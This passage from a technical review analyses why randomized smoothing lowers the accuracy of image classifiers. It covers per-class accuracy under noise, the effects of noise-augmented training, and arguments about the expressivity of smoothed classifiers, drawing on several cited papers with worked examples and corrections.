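If some classes occupy smaller or narrower regions than others, smoothing should reduce accuracy more on those classes. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore measured the accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class separately. They report that, with noise training, accuracy on cats, the worst class, falls from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00. The highest accuracy for any class falls over the same range from 92% (automobiles) to 68% (ships). Their table of averages gives slightly different values and covers more noise levels.

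| Noise level σ | Worst class | Best class | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles as σ rises to 1.00. It then narrows, but only because the worst class's accuracy is already near zero while the best class's keeps falling.

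Súkeník and colleagues found the same trend in eight independent runs per setting. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes rose from 7.6 points at σ = 0.12 to 12.2 at σ = 0.50. On MNIST, where overall accuracy stayed near 99%, the standard deviation rose only from 0.75 to 0.93 points.

The inequality is larger still for certified accuracy. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) evaluated the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues. At σ = 0.50, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 41% overall and 14% for the worst class. At radius 1.0, it was 23% overall and 2% for the worst class, or one of the 50 images tested in that class. With so few images, the margin of error for each class is up to 14 points, but both gaps are wider than that. On Tiny-ImageNet,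 a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, a more recent network's certified accuracy at radius 0 was 65% overall and 26% for the worst class.

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that training with noise offsets part of the shrinkage. To isolate the effect of the vote, they also smoothed networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained only on clean images. They reported the lowest and highest class accuracies, along with the quartiles.

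| Data set | σ | Lowest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 78% | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0% | 8% | 15% | 24% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 14% | 66% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 0% | 36% | 52% | 66% | 96% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 82% |
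| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, one class has 98% accuracy and at least eight of the other nine are at or near zero. The base classifier must be assigning most noisy images to one class, whatever they show. This is an extreme case of what the theorems describe, with one region covering nearly all the space where noisy copies land. ImageNet classes keep their accuracy better under light noise, as expected with larger images, but at σ = 0.50 at least three quarters of them are also at zero.

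The vote can overturn correct predictions even if these classes don't occupy compact regions. Cohen and colleagues point out that in high dimensions noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones. A network trained only on clean photographs has never seen labeled examples of the noisy images it votes on, so nothing in its training prevents one class from winning most of the votes.

The differences in accuracy between classes under noise training may also have a simpler explanation. The accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 networks already ranges from 78% to 96% across classes. If noise hides fine detail, it should do the most harm to classes that depend on that detail, such as cats, which are easy to confuse with dogs. The near-equal accuracies on MNIST fit this explanation and the geometric one equally well. Distinguishing between them would require measuring how far each class's region extends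 around its images, which class-wise accuracies do not show.

### Testing the argument on the pixel cube

Mohapatra and colleagues draw one conclusion that existing results can test. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so all images lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the smallest ball around the cube has radius √d/2. For two classes, Theorem 4 then puts the vanishing point at or below

(√d/2) × √2/√d = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71,

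whatever the number of dimensions. If the region of a class stays within this ball, the smoothed classifier cannot certify a single input of that class once σ exceeds 0.71.

The exact calculation shows that, for images of realistic size, the ball vanishes at a lower noise level, σ = 0.50. A region confined to the cube vanishes at an even lower level, about 0.14 for CIFAR-10, because a noisy copy leaves the cube if any of its 3,072 values drops below 0 or rises above 1.

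Yet the noise-trained ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues still has a clean accuracy of 44% at σ = 1.00. A 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, so the noise vector at this σ has a length of about 388. The ball around the cube has a radius of only 194, so practically every noisy copy lands outside it, and the correct votes come from there. The assumption that a class's region lies inside the ball fails even when there are many classes, because such a region would vanish at σ = 0.503 even if one vote in a thousand were enough to win.

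The regions of trained classifiers must therefore extend well beyond the cube. On CIFAR-10 this holds for every class, since even the worst one keeps 21% accuracy at σ = 1.00. Mohapatra and colleagues' bound is correct, but its premise does not hold for the networks people use with smoothing.

The theorems on cones allow unbounded regions, but they make another strong assumption about shape. A circular cone is narrow in every sideways direction at once, so noise in all d − 1 of those directions can help push a copy out. Decision regions need not have this shape. For example, if a linear classifier scores ten classes and picks the highest, each region has at most nine flat boundaries and extends without limit both ways along thousands of other directions. No cone narrower than a half-space can contain such a region, so Theorem 5 does not apply.

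Such a region can still shrink at its corners, but the amount does not depend on the dimension. Where two flat boundaries meet at a right angle, a point at distance a from both receives a share Φ(a/σ)² of the votes. It keeps its majority if a is more than 0.54σ, so the corner moves inward by 0.77σ along the diagonal. At σ = 0.5 that is 0.39, in 2 dimensions or in 3,072. In 3,072 dimensions, the tip of a circular cone with the same opening angle moves inward by 28, about 70 times as far. The two regions differ only in the number of directions in which they are narrow.

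The theorems explain how a vote can overturn a correct prediction and why this happens first in compact regions. They do not predict the loss of about 32 points at σ = 1.00 on ImageNet, because that depends on where training placed the boundaries far from any photograph and on how many directions matter there. They also do not cover images whose noisy copies contain too little information to identify the object. Redrawing the decision regions would not restore a reliable majority for those images.

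## Why is the classifier trained on noisy images, and what does that training cost?

At σ = 0.50, noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by nearly 28 in Euclidean distance, while two randomly chosen photographs from the data set are typically no more than about 20 apart. A network trained only on clean images therefore classifies inputs far from anything in its training set. Pal and Sulam (2023) call this an out-of-distribution problem in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. Unusually, the certification method itself creates the difference between training and test inputs.

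The mismatch lowers accuracy substantially. Mohapatra and colleagues give only per-class accuracies for smoothed networks trained without noise, but CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so we can work out a range for the overall accuracy. The table compares this range with the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reached by training with noise.

| Noise level σ | Voting without noise training | Voting with noise training |
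|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 21–31% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 7–14% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 10–20% | 66% |

A vote by an ordinary network is hardly better than random guessing when σ is 0.25 or higher. Training on noisy images raises accuracy by at least 46 percentage points at every noise level in the table.

### What noise training minimises

Cohen and colleagues justify noise training by starting from the vote. For the vote to be right, a sensible aim is to make P(f(x + ε) = c) large for every training image x with label c. Gradient-based training cannot work on this probability directly, because the returned class jumps from one value to another. They therefore replace the returned class with q(x + ε), the probability that the network assigns to class c before it picks a winner. Jensen's inequality then gives

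−log E[q(x + ε)] ≤ E[−log q(x + ε)],

where E is the average over the noise. The right-hand side is the usual training loss (cross-entropy) on noisy copies. Noise training thus lowers an upper bound on a smooth version of the quantity that matters. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the noise-training loss as a lower bound, which reverses the inequality.

A loss of zero would make every vote correct, but under heavy noise no network gets close to zero, and the two sides of the inequality can then rank networks differently. Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.001 on the rest. Network B gives it 0.45 on every copy. The correct class gets 80% of the votes from A and none from B. Yet the noise-training loss is 1.39 for A and 0.80 for B, because the logarithm makes the loss very large on the copies where A is confidently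 wrong. The left-hand side is 0.23 for A and 0.80 for B, which ranks them correctly.

### Removing one step at a time

Gao and colleagues tested noise training and voting separately on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For ImageNet they used the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. Each vote used 10,000 noisy copies.

The first experiment kept the vote but dropped noise training. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, with or without noise training, but it collapsed at a lower noise level when the network had trained only on clean images. That was about the level where the vote began to stop attacks. Lighter noise therefore doesn't remove the need for noise training, because noise light enough to preserve an ordinary network's accuracy gives little protection.

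Networks trained on noisy images were also tested without the vote, classifying each image once with no added noise. They resisted attacks about as well as they did with voting, especially at low noise levels, so some of the protection that people credit to the vote must come from the training.

How much is harder to tell. Gao and colleagues attacked the single-prediction networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. They attacked the smoothed classifiers with a variant designed for classifiers that predict by vote. Both attacks took 20 steps, and a stronger attack might affect the two kinds of classifier differently.

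### Separate noise levels for training and voting

The standard recipe uses the same noise level in training and in the vote. Pal and Sulam treat these as two settings, in a theory for two classes. Here α is the level of the training noise (not the failure rate, as earlier) and β is the level of the voting noise. Let h(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. The best possible ordinary classifier returns class 1 wherever h(x) is at least one half. Pal and Sulam take the best noise-trained classifier to follow the same rule with h averaged over noisy copies of x. They then study the excess risk:

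Δ(α, β) = error rate after training with noise α and voting with noise β − error rate of the best ordinary classifier.

Noise training is worthwhile at a given β if some positive α makes Δ(α, β) smaller than Δ(0, β).

Pal and Sulam's most general theorem gives an upper bound on Δ that grows with both α and β. The bound shrinks each decision region by a margin on all sides. If the labels are certain, this margin is the median length of the training noise plus the median length of the voting noise. An error rate can fall while an upper bound on it rises, so the bound is weak evidence for the harm from noise training that Pal and Sulam think it may hint at. The bound is also uninformative for images at most noise levels. CIFAR-10 images lie in a cube with sides of length 1, which holds no ball of radius greater than 0.5. Once β exceeds 0.009, the median length of the voting noise is greater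 than 0.5, and the theorem guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 100%.

In their theory, whether noise training helps depends on the interference distance, the distance between separate regions of class 1. They prove that noise training does harm when these regions are balls further apart than the noise can reach. The proof uses noise spread evenly over a ball, because Gaussian noise has no maximum length. Training shrinks each region independently of the others, and the vote shrinks it again. Without noise training, only the vote shrinks the regions.

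When the regions lie close together, training with noise can help by filling the gaps between them. Pal and Sulam give an example on a line, with data spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Points in a gap of width 0.04 in the middle belong to class 0, as do all points outside the data's range, and the rest belong to class 1. The voting noise is uniform over an interval of width 0.93.

- Without noise training, class 1 covers a length of 0.46. Even an input in the middle gets only 0.46/0.93, or 49%, of its votes for class 1. The vote returns class 0 everywhere and is wrong on 92% of the data.
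- With training noise of width 0.1, the noise-trained classifier assigns the gap to class 1 as well, because at most 40% of the copies of any point fall into it. Class 1 now covers 0.50 and gets 54% of the votes in the middle. The vote returns class 1 throughout the data and is wrong only in the gap, on 8% of the data.

If the gap is 0.06 wide, training noise of the same width no longer fills it. The vote then returns class 0 everywhere and is wrong on 88% of the data, whether or not the classifier was trained with noise.

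The example proves that noise training can help, but only in an unusual case. The voting noise is so wide that the smoothed classifier predicts the same class for all the data, and noise training only changes which class that is. Nearly half of the votes come from points beyond the data, where the example assigns class 0 by definition.

### What the theory leaves out

Pal and Sulam assume that training finds the best possible classifier, one that is correct at every point, even where no clean input lies. Even without noise training, their classifier therefore has trouble with noisy inputs only because of the geometry of its decision regions. A real network trained on clean images has further trouble, as the accuracies of 7–20% at σ = 0.25 and 0.50 show. Their assumption removes the mismatch between clean training images and noisy inputs that led researchers to train on noise, so their result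 that noise training can be useless is weak evidence about whether a real network needs it.

An appendix relaxes the assumption but still leaves out the mismatch. One extension allows the learnt probabilities to be off by up to a fixed amount everywhere, but it applies the same limit with and without noise training. An ordinary network is likely to be much further off on noisy images than a noise-trained one. Another extension increases the excess risk by the share of clean inputs on which the learnt classifier differs from the ideal one. This step of the proof does not hold in general, because the vote uses answers on noisy copies, so a network can agree with the ideal classifier on every clean image even though its vote is wrong for most of them.

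Their formula for the best noise-trained classifier is also limited because it gives equal weight to every clean input that could have produced a given noisy one. A noisy input is more likely to have come from a region where data are common, so the correct average weights each clean input by the density of the data there. The two averages agree where that density is uniform over the range of the noise. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so their density is far from uniform.

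In their synthetic experiments, Pal and Sulam placed discs of radius 10 at random in a 100-by-100 square, keeping a minimum distance between them, and assigned the discs to class 1. With a minimum distance of 3, noise training did not reduce the error at any level of voting noise they tried. At smaller distances, it did reduce the error once the voting noise was strong enough. These results agree with the theory, which is expected because the data follow the constructions in the proofs.

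The image experiments used networks trained at many noise levels between 0 and 1, each combined with votes at various noise levels in the same range. They covered all 10,000 MNIST test images with 100 votes each, and 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 200 votes each. On both data sets, the best training noise was above zero for every voting noise, but the two were not always equal.

They take the benefit of noise training as a sign that real data have small interference distances, though they say their theory does not imply this. The mismatch would also explain the benefit, and they know of no efficient way to measure the interference distance of real data, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations. The finding that α and β can differ is more useful because it applies directly to how people train these networks. However, they picked the best α on the same images on which they report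 the error, and the margin of error on CIFAR-10 is about 1.5 points, so a small difference between the best α and β could be due to chance.

### How noise training misplaces a boundary

Voting does not move a flat boundary between two classes, but training on noisy images can. Suppose the data are spread evenly, inputs on one side of a flat boundary belong to class 1 with a probability of 80%, and inputs on the other side always belong to class 0. The best ordinary classifier puts its boundary exactly between the two sides. After Gaussian noise of level α is added, class 1 is the more likely answer only where at least 62.5% of the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one lie on the class 1 side, since 0.8 × 62.5% is one half. This moves the boundary 0.32α into the class 1 side. At α = 0.5 the shift is 0.16, and the noise-trained classifier is wrong on 80% of the inputs in the strip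 between the old and new boundaries.

Mohapatra and colleagues found a case in which noise training misplaces a boundary even though every label is certain. All the data lie at three points on a line. In one version, half of the data are at 0 and belong to class 1, while class 2 has 40% of the data at −0.1 and 10% at 0.9. Without noise, a classifier with boundaries halfway between neighbouring points, at −0.05 and 0.45, makes no errors.

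With training noise of level 0.5, noisy copies of the points at −0.1 and 0 overlap almost completely. Of the copies that land at −0.1, 54% come from class 1, because more of the data sit at 0. A network that minimises its errors on noisy copies should therefore predict class 1 there. The class 1 region grows to span −0.60 to 0.64, with the clean inputs at −0.1 well inside it.

The following table applies the best classifier for each training noise, with and without a vote.

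| Training noise α | Voting noise β | At −0.1 (40% of data) | At 0 (50%) | At 0.9 (10%) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | right | right | right | 100% |
| none | 0.5 | right | wrong | right | 50% |
| 0.5 | none | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | right | right | right | 100% |

Without noise training, the vote at β = 0.5 overturns the correct prediction at 0, because the region of class 1 is too narrow to hold most of the noisy copies. Noise training at the same level widens that region, which corrects the vote at 0 but makes it wrong at −0.1. Training with noise α = 0.26 widens the region just enough for the vote to be right on all three points, though this works only for α between about 0.25 and 0.27. A vote with heavy noise therefore need not reduce accuracy here. The loss under the standard recipe comes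 entirely from where training put the boundary.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for a whole family of such data sets. Half of the data are at 0 and belong to class 1. The rest belong to class 2, with a share ½ − ε of all the data at −a and a share ε at ka. The numbers above correspond to a = 0.1, k = 9 and ε = 0.1. By their Theorem 2, if k is greater than e²/ε − 1 and the noise is strong enough, a classifier that is trained and votes at that noise level assigns only the distant point to class 2. The resulting gap in accuracy between the classes should be 1 − 2ε, or 80 points in the example, because a share ε of all the data is a share 2ε of class 2. The paper gives the gap as 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 the theorem requires k to be above about 73, but the failure already occurs at k = 9, so the condition on k is far stricter than it needs to be.

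Their Theorem 1 covers a version in which each point is a small Gaussian cloud. If k is greater than 1/(2ε) − 1, the region of class 1 grows in proportion to the square of the noise level. Under this condition, the few distant members of class 2 move its average position to the right of 0. Under heavy noise, the comparison between the classes depends mostly on their averages, so everything on the left looks more like class 1, including the near members of class 2. In the three-point example, the left edge of the region lies at about −0.05 − 2.2α².

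Noise training can enlarge the compact regions that the vote shrinks. Mohapatra and colleagues use this to explain why noise training reduces, but does not eliminate, the differences in accuracy between classes on CIFAR-10. They also suggest that under heavy noise, one class's region may grow into those of other classes. This remains a conjecture for images, since they did not measure how a trained network's regions change.

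### Training with more noisy copies

Mohapatra and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the unequal accuracies, that training samples the noise too sparsely. Standard noise training uses one noisy copy of an image at each step, so they trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10, 25 and 50 copies at a time and recorded the accuracy of the worst and best classes after voting.

| Noisy copies per image | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
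|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% / 94% | 55% / 90% | 46% / 84% | 22% / 73% |
| 10 | 76% / 96% | 68% / 92% | 51% / 84% | 28% / 74% |
| 25 | 78% / 96% | 65% / 93% | 52% / 81% | 27% / 72% |
| 50 | 68% / 97% | 48% / 84% | 0% / 87% | 3% / 64% |

With 10 or 25 copies, the worst class gained between 5 and 13 points and the gap to the best class narrowed, though it stayed wide under heavy noise. With 50 copies the gain disappeared, and at σ = 0.50 the worst class fell to 0%. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from how noise training works rather than the number of samples.

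The results up to 25 copies support that view, but the collapse at 50 does not. In expectation, the loss on one random copy already equals the intended average loss, so extra copies make the estimate steadier and leave the objective unchanged. They do not reduce a bias in the estimate, although the paper describes them that way. The drop in worst-class accuracy from 52% with 25 copies to 0% with 50 is therefore more likely to come from how the training proceeded, for instance from a learning rate that no longer suits the steadier gradients. The paper reports no spread across repeated runs for this experiment, so a failed run is also possible. It doesn't report overall accuracy either, so it is unclear whether 10 or 25 copies would reduce the total loss of accuracy or only spread it more evenly across classes.

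### How much of the loss comes from each step?

At σ = 0.50, smoothing lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 94% to 66%. Adding the vote to an ordinary network lowers accuracy by 74 to 84 points, and noise training then restores 46 to 56. In this order, the vote causes the whole loss and training repairs most of it. If noise training is counted first, its share is any accuracy lost when the noise-trained network classifies each clean image once, and the vote accounts for the rest. Gao and colleagues plotted the noise-trained network's accuracy without the vote but did not state its value. The two orders may divide the loss differently because noise training changes the regions on which the vote acts.

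In the three-point example, a different base classifier recovers all of the lost accuracy under the same vote. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, Sun and colleagues' denoising classifier recovers about 7 of the 28 lost points, so the vote does not make the loss of those 7 points unavoidable, although a stronger network may account for some of the difference. At σ = 1.00 it recovers only 1 point, so there is less evidence that a better base classifier would help under heavy noise.

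Mohapatra and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Pal and Sulam agree that noise training makes smoothed image classifiers more accurate, but they disagree about what causes the remaining loss of accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute it to the vote, which shrinks the regions of compact classes, and they consider noise training an incomplete remedy. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to noise training, which they argue reduces the number of ways a network can label its training points. Pal and Sulam argue that both the vote and noise training can shrink a region, and that the spacing of the regions determines whether the training does more good than harm.

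Papers also disagree about how much noise to use in training. Gao and colleagues credit Cohen and colleagues with observing that training and voting should use the same noise level, but Pal and Sulam found that other combinations can be better. Both may be right, because Cohen and colleagues mainly wanted high certified accuracy, while Pal and Sulam measured clean accuracy. In the three-point example with β = 0.5, training noise of 0.26 gives 100% clean accuracy, but the vote is nearly tied on 90% of the data, where the certified radius is only about 0.02. Matching training noise of 0.5 gives 60% clean accuracy, and every correct prediction has a certified radius above 0.25. At a radius of 0.2, certified accuracy is therefore 10% with the lower training noise and 60% with the matching noise.

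## Does smoothing reduce what a classifier can express?

Gao and colleagues (2020) argue that smoothing lowers accuracy because it restricts the set of available classifiers. Their main theorem is that above a critical noise level, no smoothed classifier can produce certain labellings of the training inputs. If the correct labelling is one of these, even the best smoothed classifier makes errors that better training cannot remove.

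With N training inputs and two classes, there are 2^N possible labellings. A labelling is realisable if some classifier in the hypothesis class reproduces it without error. Gao and colleagues assume that every labelling is realisable before noise is added. This is reasonable for large networks, which can memorise even randomly labelled training sets.

### A vote among the training inputs

The theorem is about a formula that stands in for the network. To classify a point x, each training input x′ contributes a vote for its own label, and the weight of the vote is the density of the noise at x − x′. For Gaussian noise, after dividing by a constant, the weight is

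w(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

A training input has weight 1 at its own position, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The rule assigns x the class with the largest total weight, or leaves x unclassified if there is a tie. Applying the rule at every training input turns one labelling into a second, which may be identical to the first. For Gao and colleagues, the labellings realisable under noise are those the rule can produce.

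This formula gives the classifier that makes the fewest errors on noisy copies of the N inputs. If a learner trains on unlimited noisy copies, each class's share of the copies that land at x equals its share of the total weight there. For evenly spread inputs, Pal and Sulam's averaging formula is the continuous counterpart of this formula.

Both formulas describe the ideal result of noise training, before any vote over noisy copies of a test input. Gao and colleagues call their rule a proxy for smoothing. The real vote depends on the base classifier's predictions throughout the input space, which the training set does not determine. Pal and Sulam also read the theorem as a result about retraining on noisy data.

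Gao and colleagues illustrate the rule with nine points in the plane. The point (1, 0.5) is labeled −1 and the other eight are labeled +1. The noise is uniform over a disc of radius σ, so each training input has one full vote at every point within σ of it and none farther away.

- At σ = 1/8, no point is within reach of another, since the closest two are 0.45 apart. Every point keeps its label, and the same would happen with any of the 512 possible labellings.
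- At σ = 1/2, Gao and colleagues report that the −1 point loses its label. Its nearest neighbour is exactly 0.5 away, on the edge of the disc. If the edge counts, the vote is a one-to-one tie and the point has no class. Under their printed definition the edge does not count, and the point keeps its label.
- At σ = 2, three +1 points are clearly within reach of the −1 point and outvote it by three to one. The rule now assigns +1 to all nine points.

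With Gaussian weights, the −1 point would lose its label at σ ≈ 0.52, where the combined weight of its neighbours passes 1.

### The critical noise level

Theorem 6 of Gao and colleagues applies to any training set of at least three distinct inputs. It states that there is a threshold noise level below which every labelling is realisable and above which at least one is not. For Gaussian noise, the threshold is the smallest σ at which some input x satisfies

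Σ w(x, x′) = 1, summing over all the other training inputs x′.

Below the threshold, each input's own weight of 1 is greater than the combined weight of all the others. Each input therefore keeps its label whatever labels the others have, so smoothing leaves every labelling unchanged.

Above the threshold, there is at least one input, x*, where the combined weight of the other inputs exceeds x*'s own weight of 1. If every input is labelled +1, the rule returns +1 everywhere. If only x* is relabelled −1, the rule still returns +1 at x* because the other inputs outweigh it. Every other input also keeps its +1 label, because its own weight of 1 favours +1 and the weight against it is less than 1. Two different starting labellings therefore give the same result. Since there are only as many starting labellings as possible results, there is at least one labelling the rule can't produce.

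With only two inputs, neither can outvote the other, because the weight at any positive distance is less than 1. A third input makes it possible for two to combine against one. For three inputs at equal distances D from each other, the threshold is D/√(2 ln 2), or about 0.85D. Above it, the label that at least two of them share wins at all three, and the number of realisable labellings drops from eight to two. (With the disc noise of the nine-point example, two inputs within reach of each other can tie, so even two inputs can lose labellings. The argument for three needs weights that fall strictly with distance.)

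The published proof also identifies the missing labelling as the one in which x* alone has the label −1. This is correct for noise just above the threshold if x* is the only input that the others can outvote, but it can be wrong under heavier noise. Take inputs at 0, 1, 1.2 and 1.3 on a line, with σ = 1. The other three can outvote the input at 0, since their combined weight there is 1.52. Suppose the inputs at 0 and 1 start with the label −1 and the other two with +1. The input at 1 is outvoted by 1.94 to 1.61 and changes to +1, while the input at 0 keeps its label by 1.61 to 0.92. The result is −1 at 0 and +1 elsewhere, which is impossible according to the proof. The theorem still holds, because the counting argument does not depend on which labelling is missing.

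### How much noise does it take?

If all N inputs are at the same distance D from each other, the threshold is

σ = D / √(2 ln(N − 1)).

For D = 10 and N = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.15. The CIFAR-10 training images cannot all be equidistant, because 50,000 equidistant points require at least 49,999 dimensions and the images have 3,072. But the formula still gives a lower bound on the threshold if no two inputs are closer than D, because the combined weight of the other inputs is then at most (N − 1) exp(−D²/2σ²).

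A distance of 10 is about half the typical distance between two CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise levels commonly used on this data set, 0.12 to 1.00, are all well below 2.15. On this estimate, smoothed classifiers can still produce any labelling at σ = 0.50, where clean accuracy has fallen by 28 points, and at σ = 1.00, where it has fallen by 47.

Near-duplicates can make the threshold much lower, because it depends on the most crowded input in the training set. Two other images within 1.18σ of an image are enough to outweigh it, since each has a weight above one half. But near-duplicates usually show the same object and have the same label, in which case they don't prevent the correct labelling. A data set can therefore cross the threshold at a very low noise level without any loss of accuracy.

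The theorem also guarantees only one missing labelling. In the equidistant case we can count them. If k inputs belong to the smaller class, the larger class outvotes them when w is greater than 1/(N − 2k + 1), where w is the common weight between any two inputs. With five inputs, this gives:

| Noise level σ | Realisable labellings, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| below 0.60D | 32 |
| between 0.60D and 0.85D | 22 |
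| above 0.85D | 2 |

With 50,000 inputs, the first labellings that a smoothed classifier can no longer realise as σ increases are those in which one input's label differs from all the rest. There are 100,000 of these, while the total number of labellings has more than 15,000 digits. With D = 10, the classifier can still realise half of all labellings at σ ≈ 3.2.

A smoothed classifier can express labellings with two equally large classes at every noise level. Each input's own class keeps a slight lead, because the input's weight of 1 is greater than the weight of any single input in the other class. The same is true with ten equally large classes. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so if its images were equidistant, a smoothed classifier could express the correct labelling however heavy the noise.

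### What follows for accuracy?

Gao and colleagues distinguish two cases above the threshold. The best available classifier still makes no errors if the correct labelling remains realisable; otherwise, the approximation error is positive. To prove that the second case can occur, they choose a labelling in which one input has a different label from all the others. Real data are rarely labelled this way. In MNIST, as they note, digits of the same class tend to lie close together, so most of the weight around an image supports the right label.

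Their analysis also draws its test inputs from the training inputs, so "100% test accuracy" means accuracy on points that the learner may already have seen. The number of realisable labellings does not determine how well a classifier does on new images.

A neural network does not add up weights over its training set as the formula does, and its accuracy behaves differently. If the images are at least 10 apart, the formula keeps training accuracy at 100% until σ passes 2.15. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the training accuracy of smoothed networks falls consistently as the noise rises. Heavier noise also made random labels harder for a network to fit, but a network can fail to fit a labelling even when it is realisable. On new images, the formula is probably less accurate than a network. Under light noise, the closest training image carries nearly all the weight, so the formula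 copies the label of the nearest neighbour, which is a weak method for classifying photographs.

Gao and colleagues motivate the theorem with a no-free-lunch result from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. For any two-class learner whose training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some classifier is perfect, but the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a classifier with an error of at least 1/8. Gao and colleagues extend this to more than two classes without proof. The result holds for every learner, including one that never uses noise, so it cannot explain why smoothing makes a classifier less accurate.

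They add that one can easily construct data on which a classifier makes training errors only after smoothing. This is true, but the errors arise because of the shape of the decision regions, not because smoothed classifiers can produce too few labellings.

### A free choice of base classifier

A smoothed classifier takes a vote among the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Smoothing does not restrict what the base classifier can express, which Cohen and colleagues count as an advantage. They contrast smoothing with the method of Wong and colleagues, whose training tends to push many of a network's weights to zero.

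*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing (2020)* makes a seemingly opposite point, that smoothed functions are only a subset of all classifiers. Both statements are correct. Vote shares under Gaussian noise vary smoothly from one input to the next, so they can't jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary. This restricts how the classifier behaves over the whole input space, but not which labels it can return on a finite training set.

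For any finite set of distinct inputs, any labelling and any noise level, there is a base classifier whose smoothed version reproduces the labelling. The derivation below uses two standard mathematical facts, not a published theorem about smoothing. For two classes, it has four steps.

1. Let b₁, …, b_N be the densities of the noisy copies of the N inputs. These bell curves are linearly independent, which means that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. To see why, suppose that such a sum is zero and cancel the factor exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²), which all the curves share. What remains is a sum of exponentials exp(z·xᵢ/σ²) with constant coefficients. Let z go to infinity in a direction along which the inputs all have different positions. One exponential outgrows the rest, so its coefficient must be zero. Remove it and repeat until none is left.
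2. Because the curves are independent, there is a bounded function u whose average over the noisy copies of each input equals that input's label, +1 or −1. It can be a weighted sum of the bell curves. Finding the weights means solving N linear equations in N unknowns, and independence guarantees a solution.
3. Let the base classifier return +1 at a point z with probability ½ + c·u(z), where c is small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. The share of votes for +1 is then ½ + c at every input labelled +1 and ½ − c at every input labelled −1, so the vote is right on all of them. This base classifier makes random predictions, which the robustness theorem of Cohen and colleagues explicitly allows.
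4. A deterministic base classifier can do the same. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, if a random classifier can produce a given set of N vote shares, some fixed division of the input space into two regions produces exactly the same shares.

With more than two classes, a similar construction ensures that, for every input, the correct class gets more votes than any other class, though not necessarily more than half of the votes.

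Smoothing loses some labellings under Gao and colleagues' rule because the training labels determine the base classifier. If the base classifier is unrestricted, its regions can be wherever they help the vote, including far from any training input. In Mohapatra and colleagues' three-point data set, for example, changing the base classifier was enough to make the same vote right on every point.

The proof does not show whether training would find such a base classifier, or how well it would perform on new inputs. It also allows the vote margin c, the distance between the winning share and one half, to be extremely small.

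### How close does the vote become?

Let p be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to some class. Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so it changes by at most d/σ over a distance d. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to derive the certified radius, but it also limits the vote margin.

The proof uses the same worst case as the certified radius. Move x in a unit direction v. The share p then changes at the rate

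(1/σ) E[f(x + σZ) (Z·v)],

where Z is standard Gaussian noise and f equals 1 where the base classifier returns the class and 0 elsewhere. Among all f with the same average p, this rate is highest when f equals 1 on the copies that lie furthest forward in the direction v. That set is a half-space, and the rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two leaves 1/σ.

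Salman and colleagues also give a simpler bound on how fast p itself can change. At σ = 1, this bound is √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance. They state that both bounds give the same guarantee when the vote is close, but the simpler bound as printed gives only half the radius. Replacing f with f − ½ in their proof halves the constant to about 0.40, and the two bounds then agree for close votes.

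Now take two inputs from opposite classes at a distance d from each other. If the vote gives each its correct class with a share of at least s, then moving from one to the other must take Φ⁻¹ of the first class's share from at least Φ⁻¹(s) down to at most −Φ⁻¹(s). The Lipschitz property therefore requires

s ≤ Φ(d/2σ).

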